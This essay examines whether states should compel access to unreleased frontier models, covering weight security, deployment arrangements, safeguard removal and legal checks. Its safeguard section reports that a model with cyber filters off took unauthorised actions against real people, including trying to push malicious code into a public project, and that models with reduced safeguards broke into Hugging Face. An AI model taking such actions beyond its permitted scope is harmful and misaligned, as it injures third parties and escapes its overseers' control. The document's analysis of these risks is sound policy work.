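On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated company network. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the network's security design had been reviewed and that nobody had planted a way in. The model still broke in on all 12 attempts. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a typical attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

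The institute ran the test with the model's cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not show that an ordinary customer could break into a real company. It is a better guide to what someone with stolen weights could do, because that person could also run the model without the safeguards.

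A stolen model gives less of an advantage as other models catch up. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A leak would therefore do most of its damage in roughly the first six months. The institute tested only hacking, so the gap could be longer or shorter for a model that can help design pathogens.

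### Four places to run the model

Suppose the health ministry wins its case and virologists may use the unreleased model. The risk then depends on where the model runs.

| Arrangement | Who could steal or misuse the model | Who could stop misuse | Can the transfer be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote use on the developer's servers | The ministry's users, anyone who steals their passwords, and thieves already targeting the developer | The developer, the ministry or the developer's home government | Yes, except for answers already given |
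| Dedicated instance in a government cloud | The same people, plus staff of the cloud company | The government, the cloud company, and the developer if it keeps control of the copy | Mostly, if nobody has copied the files |
| Weights in a secured state facility | Officials, contractors and foreign spies | Only the state | Only if the state deletes every copy |
| Weights passed to third parties or other states | Anyone with access at any recipient, and anyone who steals from one | Each recipient, for its own copy only | No |

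Remote use adds users without creating another copy of the weights. A spy who steals a virologist's password can use the model until somebody notices, but cannot copy the weights. The developer can also watch for abuse. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how in September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The group had already broken into a few of them, so monitoring is imperfect, but Anthropic could not have monitored the group's use at all if the group had been running its own copy.

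In a government cloud, a separate copy of the model runs on machines reserved for the state. The ministry might want this so that patient records stay on government systems. The developer may then see less of what users do, and the cloud company's staff become another possible source of leaks. One remedy is confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted even during processing, so that the people running the machine cannot read the weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed security experts for its study of weight theft. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

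A secured state facility could protect the weights from outsiders better than the developer does, because the state can disconnect its facility completely, while the developer has to serve customers over the internet. But governments lose secrets too. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. A state could not recall leaked weights, just as the NSA could not recall the hacking tools taken from it after a group published them in April 2017. Within a month, attackers had used one of those tools in WannaCry, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

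Passing the weights to third parties is the riskiest arrangement. RAND counts one certain leak of a leading model and a second that arguably qualifies, and in both cases the developer had already given the model to outsiders. Meta shared LLaMA with approved researchers in February 2023, and a copy was public about a week later. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model.

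The risk also grows with the number of recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year and that the sites fail independently. The chance that at least one of ten sites loses them that year is then 18%. For 27 sites, one for each EU member state, it is 42%. This is why a developer might accept one government copy but strongly oppose a plan to share it among allies.

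### What it takes to protect the weights

RAND's 2024 study is still the usual starting point for discussing weight security. It defined five levels by the attackers that a system should usually be able to stop:

| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations |
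| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including hacking, bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another. The list also includes stealing a less secure copy instead of the well-guarded original. A state that demands its own copy therefore has to protect it at least as well as the developer protects the original.

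RAND suggests two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The ministry could accept such a limit because its thousands of virologists need the model's answers but not its weights.

In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. In 2025 IFP, an American think tank, proposed a national effort to reach level 5, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on US rules for classified facilities. But *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still describes securing weights against the most capable attackers as one of the hardest problems in the field. It suggests protecting the weights with special hardware, which could eventually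 let a developer place a model in a sensitive government site without relying only on the site's staff for security.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which is roughly RAND's level 3, while others have made no public security commitments. The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is mildly reassuring, although many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

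Governments are harder to assess because they keep details of their most secure facilities secret. A military intelligence agency may be able to meet level 4 or 5, but a health ministry almost certainly cannot, so it would have to ask such an agency to hold the weights. Involving an intelligence agency in a public health programme would create another problem.

The standard is also rising because AI helps attackers. RAND sorted attackers partly by money and skill, and a model that can break into a hardened network for $168 gives a small group some of the abilities of a large one. A facility that met level 3 in 2024 may now need stronger defences to stop the same criminals.

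EU law already requires developers of the most capable models to prevent the models from being stolen. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that developers must guard against insiders and against a model copying itself out of their control. These duties apply to developers, so a law on compelled access would need to place similar duties on any agency that received the weights.

### Running a model without its safeguards

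A state can make a model more dangerous even if the weights stay on the developer's own servers. If it orders the developer to remove the safeguards, the model may help develop a bioweapon as readily as a drug. Two incidents in July 2026 showed that removing safeguards can go wrong even when experts are in charge.

The first was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for a test and wrongly believed that the test environment was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, though much of the press said the models had "gone rogue". They argue that the models did what OpenAI had asked and that nobody had reliably enforced any limits.

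The second incident happened under a government's control, at the AI Security Institute. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off. In 10 of those runs, the models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected the code.

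The institute found no resulting harm and stopped the exercise within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. Staff had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran, and the institute admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It has since begun adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. In October the AI Security Institute published an update on these changes and the work that remained.

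A health ministry during an epidemic would be in more of a hurry than the institute and would probably know less about AI. It could reduce the risk by asking the developer to relax only the filters on virology, only for named researchers, and to keep the safeguards against hacking. Virologists looking for drug candidates may also not need a model that can act freely on the internet.

Such a narrow exception is possible only while somebody controls the filters. Once a state has the weights, it can run the model without the filters and, as the AI Security Institute notes, often easily undo the model's training to refuse requests. If the ministry instead orders the developer to retrain the model, the developer must also protect a second, more dangerous set of weights.

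### The case for giving states access anyway

Supporters of compelled access can argue that refusing it is also dangerous. Attackers will get capable models sooner or later, by stealing them, misusing accounts or downloading open-weight models. A state without equally good models has to defend its hospitals and power stations with weaker tools. Woodward and Rogoyski compare such a state to an underfunded organisation that runs old software and faces attackers made stronger by AI.

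Frontier models help defenders, and can do so cheaply. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which nine British government organisations used frontier models to search their own public code. They found 407 weaknesses and fixed all the critical ones. Using the models cost £13,000, or about £32 per weakness.

Outside government, Mozilla's Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release after Mythos Preview found them, according to *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote it days after the June order that shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5. More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless, arguing that it took tools away from defenders while attackers could find similar abilities elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski add that some businesses had built the models into their work and had to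 stop mid-task.

A secured state facility could also shut out a developer's foreign staff, as the June order did. RAND's top security level calls for the same protection as top-secret information, and US security clearances are normally open only to citizens. Some of the engineers who know a model best might therefore be barred from the building where the government ran it.

Supporters can also point out that companies are not especially safe custodians of their models. OpenAI believed its test environment was isolated when it was not. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) argues that AI developers are more like private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories than drug companies, and that a business cannot be expected to hold off a determined foreign state alone. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, also want the federal government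 to treat the developers' security as a national responsibility.

These arguments are strong, but most of them support remote access or better protection for developers rather than a second copy of the weights. The British organisations needed only access to the models and some skilled staff. The centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how people used it, and that many models near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. Flaws also have to be fixed once they are found, and a government copy of the model would not supply the people needed to do that. Krikorian reports that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects by late May, of which 97 had been patched.

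If companies protect weights badly, the most direct remedy is to help them improve their security, since making a second copy would not make the first any safer. Intelligence agencies could share classified warnings about foreign hackers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says developers lack.

A state has a better case for holding weights when it cannot rely on a connection to the developer. In a war, an enemy might cut the cables, or the developer's home government might issue a denial order. Some code is also too sensitive to send to a company's servers. The British pilot avoided this problem by starting with public code, but its next phase will include closed systems. A dedicated instance in a government cloud would meet the secrecy concern at less risk than a full transfer. A state without its own developer could keep an open-weight model in reserve in case it loses its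 connection, which would add no risk of theft because anyone can already download the weights.

### Misuse by the state, and possible checks

A government could also turn emergency access against its own people. A model that traces an epidemic through patient records could also search private messages to find protesters. Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance was one of the two restrictions that Hegseth tried to remove. A badly drafted emergency order might suspend all of a developer's usage restrictions even if the ministry only needed to lift the one on pathogens.

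Singapore's experience during the COVID-19 pandemic is a small warning that data collected for an emergency can become available for other purposes. The government had said it would use data from its contact-tracing app only for tracing contacts. In January 2021 it acknowledged that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then restricted this to serious crimes.

A time limit is the simplest check. Access would end after, say, 90 days unless the legislature voted to extend it. A time limit is a much weaker check if the executive can renew its own powers. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Time limits work much better for remote access, because the developer can close the accounts on the last day. If the ministry holds the weights, ending access depends on officials deleting them.

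Logs would record who used the model and for what. With remote access, the developer can keep a record that the ministry cannot alter. In a state facility, the government that might misuse the model would hold the only copy of the log, unless the law required it to send another to an outside body immediately. Logs of epidemic research would contain medical data, so they would need protection too.

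Courts could approve the purpose of an order beforehand, or within days if the emergency left no time, but they need to hear more than the government's side. From 2006, a secret US court repeatedly approved the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records after hearing only from the government. In 2015, an appeals court ruled that the law had not authorised the programme. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises President Trump's June executive order on AI for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass judicial accountability. Krikorian wants any future shutdown to require a published threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks, and the same requirements would suit an order to supply a model.

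Independent inspectors could check whether officials were following the order. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. Wasil and colleagues proposed resident inspectors for AI companies, and a legislature could send similar inspectors into a ministry using a compelled model. They would need the right to read the logs, question staff and report to the legislature without the ministry's permission. Even then, they could count the copies of the weights in a state facility but could not rule out another copy elsewhere.
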